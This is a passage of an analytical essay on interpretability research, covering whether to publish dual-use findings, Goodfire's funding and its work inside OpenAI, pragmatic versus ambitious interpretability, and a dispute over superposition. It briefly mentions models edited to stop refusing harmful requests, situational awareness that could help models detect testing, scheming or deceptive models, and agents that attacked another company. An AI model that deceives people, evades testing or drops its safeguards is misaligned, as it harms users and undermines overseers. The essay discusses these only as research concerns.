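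The second row could be realistic for findings directly about safety, because safety researchers would already be looking for ways to use them. The third reflects another objection from the H3 discussion. If capabilities are easier to improve because there are many ways to do it, one more way may hardly help, while safety researchers who have no workable method could benefit enormously from their first. The third row also applies if engineers would have found the improvement six days later anyway. In several of the cases graded earlier, they could plausibly have found it another way.

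The numbers of researchers and the probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real values well enough to calculate an answer for the whole field. But the model shows that a large capabilities workforce is a reason for secrecy only in some cases. That reason is strongest for general ideas that would be hard to find any other way.

### Open publication or a trusted network

Instead of publishing the idea or keeping it secret, researchers can share it in a network like the one Soares proposed. Suppose 100 safety researchers in the network learn of it, and each has the higher chance from the second row. If nobody leaks the idea, safety gains 3.80 months and capabilities gain nothing, so the net benefit is 3.80 months, compared with 1.92 from publishing. Sharing within a network can therefore be better than publishing, even when publishing is better than secrecy.

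But the calculation leaves out most of the drawbacks of secrecy. 1a3orn argued that people underestimate these drawbacks when they imagine someone solving interpretability with one brilliant insight. Much of the field's output is software, which improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and make small changes. A private network of 100 people would find fewer faults and build fewer features.

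An interpretability researcher in the H3 discussion thought that a thriving academic field was extremely valuable, that barriers to publishing would seriously harm it, and that this outweighed some capability externalities. He also told junior researchers to worry less, since their first paper was very unlikely to have any effect, good or bad. An academic at the University of Melbourne added that his colleagues would publish machine-learning papers anyway, so persuading some of them to work on interpretability would be progress even if their topics also helped capabilities.

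Attracting new recruits to interpretability is a strong reason for openness if they would otherwise have worked on capabilities. It is a weaker reason if they choose projects to impress colleagues who build more powerful models. One opponent of publishing warned that those colleagues would give the most prestige to whatever helped them most. He also argued that developers respond to better understanding by building bigger and more complicated networks, which offsets the gains as fast as researchers make them. Recent designs offer some support for this. Researchers spent years explaining attention sinks in ordinary transformers, and some of the newest models have gates that largely remove sinks and fixed-state layers that work differently.

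The case for withholding is clearest when researchers can say what a specific finding would allow someone to build. Physicists who withheld results about graphite in nuclear reactors had a particular danger in mind, and they did not stop publishing physics in general. The policy that Hobbhahn and Chan recommended fits this example, but it requires researchers to recognise a dangerous finding in advance. With the 2022 induction-head paper, the researchers would have had to foresee that others would turn a test for copying into a design for new layers within months.

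### Studying values instead of general mechanisms

Another way to reduce externalities is to study only what matters for safety. A participant in the H3 discussion recommended research on how models represent values and how people can influence them. He contrasted Anthropic's broad study of transformers, which had inspired H3 and Hyena, with work on activation additions, which change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. He reasoned that if capabilities are easier to improve than safety, unfocused research will mostly produce capability gains.

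Later results on preventative steering give this proposal some support. The method, which also adds a vector, reduces bad traits and hardly changes exam scores, so it seems unlikely to help a developer build a much more capable model.

But the same participant expected that solving superposition would do more harm than good. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely to deal with superposition, and safety methods such as BLOCK-EM now depend on them. If researchers had worked only on values, they might not have had the tools to find the features that represent those values. A defender of broad research also argued that it is more likely to help with unanticipated problems.

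Focusing on values doesn't prevent misuse either. Researchers have edited models so that they stop refusing harmful requests, and anyone who controls a model's weights could do the same. Another participant worried that studying when models show situational awareness (knowledge of what they are and whether someone is testing them) could help somebody strengthen it. Such findings might make models more dangerous without raising benchmark scores, so a rule based only on capability externalities would not cover them.

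### Does faster progress raise the risk?

In the model above, shorter timelines do no harm as long as safety speeds up by more. Soares accepted that publishing could improve the odds of survival even while bringing dangerous AI closer, but he doubted that it would in practice. One reason for his caution is that interpretability cannot speed up everything people need to do, such as passing laws and negotiating treaties.

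One can include this by giving each month lost for other preparations a weight w, relative to an extra month of exposure. Publishing then helps only if

s > (1 + w) c.

With w = 0.5 and 1a3orn's six months, safety would have to advance by more than 9 months instead of more than 6. People who think laws and treaties are essential will choose a higher w and so publish less, even if they agree with others about how much a finding would advance each field.

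The kind of capability also matters. Some critics of the fourth premise argue that a more capable model can be safer if people understand and control it better. But advances based on interpretability are not always interpretable themselves, because engineers can take an idea from a circuit and build a layer whose learned behaviour nobody understands. H3, for example, improved its models' memory without making clear what they stored. One reply to Soares suggested that advances based on interpretability should be interpretable, which may be true of a model built from labelled concepts.

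### What automated research changes

Participants in the 2023 discussions assumed that people would read the papers and try out the ideas. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes researchers' concern about how close leading companies are to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors without people.

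Automation probably strengthens the second premise. AI agents can read every published finding and test many of them, so fewer ideas will go unused for lack of engineering time. The agents that designed new attention layers in ASI-ARCH already took about half their ideas from the research literature.

Automation has a less certain effect on the third premise. In the last row of the table, multiplying both groups by 100 almost eliminates the capabilities advantage, because the larger group would have found the application anyway and the smaller group now has a good chance of finding it too. If companies give the extra agents only to capabilities teams, safety gains 0.18 months while capabilities gain the full six. How companies divide their compute could therefore matter more than whether any particular paper is published.

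### Goodfire's funding and safeguards

Investors now fund interpretability as a way to build models. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 in a round that included Anthropic (Verdict, *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*, 2025). Dario Amodei said the investment reflected his belief that mechanistic interpretability was among the best ways to make models understandable and steerable. In February 2026, Goodfire announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (2026). The money will support a "model design environment" for understanding, debugging and designing models at scale, according to the funding announcement on Venture Capital Access Online (2026).

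Later that year, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (2026). OpenAI was trying to understand security breaches that its models had caused. According to a summary of the report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026), Goodfire's managers expected to create more long-term value by staying independent and selling to several AI developers.

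These sums show that companies expect interpretability to be useful, but they aren't evidence that it will raise capabilities. A developer could reasonably pay a lot to find out why its agents attacked another company. But selling to several developers means any capability gains would spread quickly among them.

Thomas McGrath's February 2026 essay for Goodfire addresses the fear that interpretability will contribute to recursive self-improvement. He writes that he does not want this and that the company is not pursuing it. Goodfire aims to learn from models that already exceed human performance in one scientific field, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, and he says this does not require building a general superintelligence. He adds that because others seem to be racing towards superintelligence, Goodfire is concentrating on alignment techniques that could still work as models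 grow.

This differs in emphasis from Goodfire's earlier description of itself. In March 2025, the company's *About Us* page said its mission was to "deeply understand and thoughtfully design superintelligent AI". By May 2026, it described its aim as building "safe and powerful AI" by understanding models and not by scaling alone, and no longer named superintelligence as what it hoped to design. Both statements are compatible with McGrath's denial, since a company can want to design a superintelligent system safely without wanting AI to improve itself.

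The dual-use argument is about effects, and McGrath's denial covers only Goodfire's intentions. He also predicts that intentional design will let models learn from far fewer examples. If it does, any customer training a frontier model could use that efficiency to make the model more capable. The safeguards he describes are separate tools for training and testing, extensive testing before anyone uses the methods in a frontier training run, and research into other ways to keep the tests valid. These address the loss of an independent test, but they don't limit who may use the methods or prevent customers from using them to advance capabilities.

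Other researchers disagree about whether this work should go ahead. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) calls it a normal area of safety research and says it would be a mistake not to find out whether it helps, but leaves open whether using it in frontier models would be good overall. A critic replied that the objection was specifically to helping frontier companies use internals in training in exchange for money. The distinction is useful because small experiments can show how dangerous a method is before a company depends on it, while a commercial contract creates pressure to use the method before those experiments are finished.

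### What laboratories publish and withhold

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire and three other organisations would study its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of its findings.

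The other organisations have their own rules on disclosure. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Transluce may not share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Boise State Public Radio reports that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system and that only some may talk to employees. Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, so many safety researchers consider the programme a retreat. OpenAI says there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

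These restrictions were designed to protect confidential information, not to keep capability advances from spreading, and they produce almost the reverse of the network Soares had in mind. Its members would have shared findings with one another and kept them from people trying to build more powerful models. Under Goodfire's agreement, OpenAI, which builds some of the most powerful models, gets the findings first, and safety researchers elsewhere have to wait for whatever Goodfire publishes. This could still be good for safety if the findings help OpenAI stop dangerous behaviour during training. But if Goodfire discovers why a training run is wasting compute, OpenAI can use that to train a more capable model, whether or not anyone publishes the discovery.

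## Should the field pursue science and engineering together?

At OpenAI, Goodfire's researchers will do science and engineering at the same time. Sharkey and colleagues recommend combining the two across the whole field because they expect this to bring the fastest progress.

A scientific explanation succeeds if it is true and holds beyond the examples that suggested it, while an engineering tool succeeds if it does its job better than the alternatives, even if nobody knows why. A result can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. Gao and colleagues explained why models close nested brackets too early in long lists, but they did not use the explanation to repair a model. Registers improve vision transformers, although later experiments cast doubt on the original account of what registers store.

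### Research with two aims

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes argued for classifying research by two separate questions rather than placing it on a single line from pure to applied. The questions are whether researchers want fundamental understanding and whether they have a use in mind. Niels Bohr, who studied the structure of the atom, wanted only understanding, Thomas Edison wanted only a use, and Louis Pasteur wanted both. When a manufacturer asked Pasteur why batches of beet alcohol were spoiling, he investigated what fermentation is, and the work helped him establish that living microbes cause it.

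Research on neural networks includes all three kinds. Nanda and colleagues decoded a network that adds numbers modulo 113, although nobody needed a network for that task. ASI-ARCH searched automatically for better attention layers, without examining how they worked inside. Bai and colleagues studied why transformers fail to learn multiplication and used the answer to train one that succeeded. Research on attention sinks also began with a practical problem, when Xiao and colleagues tried to keep a chatbot running on endless text. Sun and colleagues then traced the sinks to massive activations.

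One project can therefore serve both aims. Stokes's examples do not show that such projects make faster progress, or that every worthwhile scientific question has a foreseeable use.

### The case for joint aims

The argument that the two aims help each other has four premises:

1. Applications expose false explanations. Orgad and colleagues argue that a demonstrated use is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour and is not an artefact of the analysis. Thomas McGrath, in his essay for Goodfire, expects practical tasks to reveal gaps in understanding that researchers might otherwise overlook.
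2. Applications give researchers a measure to improve against. McGrath calls this the basic engine of success in machine learning.
3. Useful results attract money and people. Goodfire is the clearest example, having raised $200 million since April 2025 with the promise of better models.
4. Science finds things that nobody working towards a specific use would look for. Orgad and colleagues accept this, and call exploratory work imperative.

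If all four are true, a field with both aims should advance faster than one with either alone.

Sparse autoencoders illustrate the first premise. If their features are the ones a model computes with, a detector that uses those features should work well. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) reports that attempts to use sparse autoencoders for practical jobs such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with two Goodfire employees, also mention that classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes did better than sparse-autoencoder features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data.

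These failures gave researchers good reason to doubt the features, and so did closer observation. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that seemed to stand for "God" might be active on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

A practical test is also never conclusive. Suppose half of all explanations are true, and engineers can build a working tool from 60 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. A working tool raises the probability that its explanation is true from 50 to 75 per cent, and a failed tool lowers it to 33 per cent. If the tool also has to beat a control, such as the same intervention with a random direction, fewer false explanations will pass. If only 5 per cent of them do, success raises the probability to 92 per cent. Comparisons with simple alternatives are therefore useful to scientists as well as customers.

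On the second premise, McGrath finds most proposed benchmarks for interpretability unconvincing because they measure things with no clear connection to outcomes that matter. He would instead measure whether interpretability tools can make training produce the desired result. Orgad and colleagues point out that researchers elsewhere in machine learning must show gains on established benchmarks, which have progressed from handwritten digits to realistic tasks. Interpretability has no agreed equivalent, and journals and conferences can accept a paper on a new method that nobody has applied to anything.

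However, a team can raise a practical score without understanding anything new. In tests by Kaczér and colleagues, the defence that worked best against emergent misalignment did not use the model's activations. An engineer should be happy to adopt it. But a team that wants to learn how models represent misalignment would need a different measure, because if it were judged only by the practical score, it would do best by giving up interpretability.

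The third premise has a similar drawback, since investors may pay only for certain kinds of research. Still, the field is small enough for new money to make a big difference. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho guessed that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers worldwide.

Ho also argues for the fourth premise. The microscope is useful for diagnosing disease, but he thinks its greater contribution was to biology, which then produced treatments that had nothing to do with optics. Orgad and colleagues give an example from language models. They rate research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it tests that action. A 2021 study by Geva and colleagues, which described a transformer's MLPs as a memory of keys and values, rates low on both. Yet it motivated later methods for editing what a model knows, some of which rate high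 on both.

### Benchmarks, pragmatism and ambition

Stephen Casper was an early advocate of testing interpretability tools on engineering tasks. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho et al., 2022), a survey he co-wrote, called for more work on diagnosing and debugging networks. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), Casper complained that researchers too often judge an explanation by how plausible it looks, and argued that a good tool should help engineers with jobs they care about.

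One of his proposed tests uses trojans, faults that researchers plant on purpose. For example, they might train an image classifier to label anything with a small smiley-face sticker as a goldfish, then see whether someone who doesn't know about the sticker can discover it with an interpretability tool. Researchers know what the right answer is in this test, which they usually don't with natural faults. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that a model developed on its own, so a tool that finds every planted fault could still miss a tendency to deceive.

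Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, moved towards Casper's view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he and his team at Google DeepMind announced that they no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer models. They now start from a long-term goal, such as detecting when a model is deceiving people, and choose a proxy task they can measure today. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and use more complicated tools only when these fail. They changed their approach partly because their sparse autoencoders had been worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent.

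The programme allows researchers to explore a model without a task in mind, but only for a limited time. They should then check what they have learned against something measurable.

A few days later, Leo Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the goal of fully understanding networks. He compared it to fixing software with a debugger, which lets a programmer follow what the program actually does instead of printing a few values and guessing what went wrong. Full understanding matters most when several explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be honest or scheming.

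Gao also disputed the claim that ambitious research lacks a measure of progress. Researchers can count the parts in a circuit and delete everything outside it to see whether the model still does the task. His team had made progress by this measure with its sparse models. But it only measures progress within interpretability, and a smaller circuit does not by itself help anyone build or check a frontier model.

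Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that such work can pay off at all. Their article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), argues roughly as follows:

1. A large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour arises from a vast number of weak interactions.
2. An explanation short enough for a person to follow will leave out much of what matters, and a complete one will be too long to follow.
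3. Researchers have tried for more than a decade, with considerable funding, and have little to show for it.
4. They should therefore study models at a higher level, as meteorologists study storms and not single molecules.

The third point is too harsh if it covers engineering, given the evidence from StreamingLLM and DuoAttention. But those methods needed only a rough account of what certain heads do, so they aren't evidence against the second point. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour working with directions for whole concepts, so they don't object to using a model's internals, and preventative steering fits their advice well.

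Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations in the field. Their proponents disagree partly about facts. Gao thinks people can eventually understand large networks in detail, Hendrycks and Hiscott think this is almost certainly impossible, and Nanda's team thinks it is unlikely to happen soon enough. They also make different guesses about whether a tool that works on today's models will work on later ones if nobody knows why it works.

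The best choice depends heavily on these estimates. Suppose complete understanding would be worth 100 units and a modest set of tools 5, and that researchers have a 60 per cent chance of building the tools. The tools then have an expected value of 3. The ambitious programme is the better choice if its chance of success is 5 per cent, which gives it an expected value of 5, but not if its chance is 2 per cent, which gives it an expected value of 2.

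Other disagreements are about priorities and would remain even if everyone accepted the same probabilities. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe from a scheming model may prefer research that aims for complete understanding, even if it is unlikely to succeed. A developer whose product makes up court cases will want tools this year. Casper's benchmarks would help this developer more than Gao's circuits, but a regulator could not use the benchmarks to find out what else is inside the model.

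### Steam engines and thermodynamics

Supporters of basic research often cite the steam engine. McGrath writes that throughout history, understanding the science behind a technology has revolutionized how people build it. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), by Dean Ball, directly compares AI to the steam engine. People knew that steam engines worked long before they knew how, and their efforts to find out led to thermodynamics.

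Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824. James Watt made the most famous improvement between those dates. He worked out that Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam because each stroke cooled the cylinder and the next had to heat it again. He moved the cooling to a separate chamber, which saved a great deal of coal. Under the grades used for AI, Watt's finding counts as a diagnosis. He measured heat carefully and knew some of the physics of his day, but he had no general theory of engines.

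Carnot's theory then told engineers something that no amount of tinkering with one machine could. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature T_hot and gives it off at T_cold can turn at most this share of the heat into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot,

with temperatures in kelvin, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 K) and cooling at 40 °C (313 K), the limit is 1 − 313/373, or 16 per cent. With steam at 200 °C (473 K), it is 34 per cent. An engineer who knows this will look for ways to use hotter steam, and won't waste years trying to get 20 per cent out of the cooler engine. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel set out to design an engine as close to Carnot's ideal as he could, although the one he built fell well short of it.

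The history supports joint aims in one respect, because Carnot found a fundamental law while trying to give France better engines. It also shows that a useful result doesn't prove the explanation behind it. Carnot thought of heat as an indestructible fluid, which is wrong, yet his main conclusion still held after physicists replaced the fluid with energy.

The comparison is weaker as a guide to interpretability. Thermodynamics describes an engine by a few quantities such as temperature and pressure, and Carnot did not need to track individual molecules. The closest equivalent in AI may be scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size, data and compute. Researchers found these laws without looking inside a model, and developers already use them to plan training. The steam engine example therefore supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice at least as well as it supports tracing circuits.

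Another of McGrath's comparisons favours understanding mechanisms. He likens ordinary training to selective breeding and intentional design to genetic engineering, which depended on understanding molecules. Both histories are real, but they don't show which one AI will resemble.

Carnot's limit also applies to every heat engine, whereas many findings about neural networks, such as the account of how GPT-2 forms its attention sink, apply to only one family of models. The theory of engines took more than a century to develop. Interpretability researchers have access to every number in the network, as Ho and Ball both note, so they can work much faster, but the architecture may still change before they finish.

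### Cammarata's essay

A dispute that began in October 2026 is a hard case for both sides because it concerns a basic assumption of the field and started inside a company that sells applications. The assumption is superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons. Nick Cammarata helped popularize it while at OpenAI. On 15 October, now at Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that he and most of the field had misread the evidence.

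His best example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model that Google built in 2014. The neuron responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as proof that models pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

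He explains most remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related uses during training. In the extracts Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr" and to some apparently random strings in web addresses. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they were words with "pr".

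The essay's figures for language models are preliminary. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of GPT-2-XL's 307,200 neurons. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a newer model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

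Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different models, used different methods and count different things. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity, so a neuron that means "cooking" when positive and "tax law" when negative would count as two clean poles. For the GPT-2-XL sample, the definition of "one main meaning" matters far more than chance, since with 500 neurons the margin of error is only about 4 percentage points.

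IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures. He also worries that a harmless neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when active with others.

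The first objection is serious because a clever person, or a language model, can find a common theme in almost any list. Ball invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, and suggests that they all come from Italy. That explanation might be a discovery or just a good guess.

A control could separate the two. Researchers would take examples from two unrelated neurons, mix them, and ask the same analysts to find one main job. If the analysts succeed with a share f of these fake neurons, and would recognise every genuine one, the true share x of single-job poles satisfies

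x + f (1 − x) = 0.9.

If f is 0.1, x is about 0.89 and the essay's estimate holds. If f is 0.6, x is 0.75. If f is 0.9, x is zero and the estimate provides no information about the model. A stricter version would also require analysts to predict new inputs that activate the neuron, such as pool tables in the V-shape account.

Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis, and Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that he separates his observations from his explanations and speculation. He promised a technical paper with the experiments on language models, but none appears to have come out. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) still cites his essay as a web page.

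The episode shows that a company with products to sell can let a researcher question the assumption behind them. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* described an early product that relied on a sparse autoencoder, and such autoencoders are much less necessary if most neurons are readable as they are. However, Goodfire had deprecated that product in February 2026, so it had less to lose. Goodfire also benefits if people believe that models are easy to interpret, because it sells interpretability.

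Goodfire's managers are not relying solely on the essay's approach either. Dan Balsam, the company's technology chief, predicted in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that no single tool would be enough. He considers MLPs fairly tractable already, but expects researchers to need other methods for attention and the residual stream.

It is unclear whether applied work helped Cammarata reach his conclusion. Goodfire lists his May 2025 project on painting with an image model's concepts as "applied research", but he found the V shape by looking at old pictures again. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that this took him about five seconds, after he had studied the model for thousands of hours. No engineering target would have given anyone a reason to return to a 2014 image model. But an engineering test could now help settle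 whether neurons are the right units. If they are, monitors and edits that use them should do at least as well as those that use sparse-autoencoder features or probes.

### One field or every project

There is a strong case for pursuing science and engineering within one field, though the same people need not do both. Applied failures gave researchers a reason to re-examine sparse autoencoders, and several useful designs started from findings that had no use when they were published. Fu and colleagues, who designed H3, only needed to read about induction heads, which others had discovered.

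Requiring every project to pursue both science and engineering would be a mistake. Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition and Geva and colleagues' account of MLPs would both have failed that requirement. Researchers might also add a token application to each paper, which would test very little. Orgad and colleagues instead want researchers to say who could act on a finding and how, and want the field to reward people who then try it.

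A stricter rule makes sense for work justified by its usefulness. If a team says its method will detect deception, the team should compare it with a prompt and a simple probe. Exploratory work needs a different check, such as whether an explanation correctly predicts the model's behaviour on inputs the researchers had not seen.

There is little evidence that pursuing science and engineering together makes the field faster. Two of the researchers who studied retrieval heads helped turn the finding into DuoAttention within six months, and Zhou and colleagues went from discovering number features to FoNE in less than a year. These cases might suggest that findings are applied sooner when the same people work on both, but H3 came out in the same year as the study of induction heads, and nobody worked on both. These examples were also chosen because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the findings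 that researchers tried and failed to apply.

Sharkey and colleagues' view that combining science and engineering is fastest is a reasonable judgement by experienced researchers, but not a measured result. No study appears to have compared the progress of groups that combine the two aims with that of groups that separate them. In the survey by Mosbach and colleagues, respondents judged how much interpretability had sped up language research, not how the field should organise its own work.
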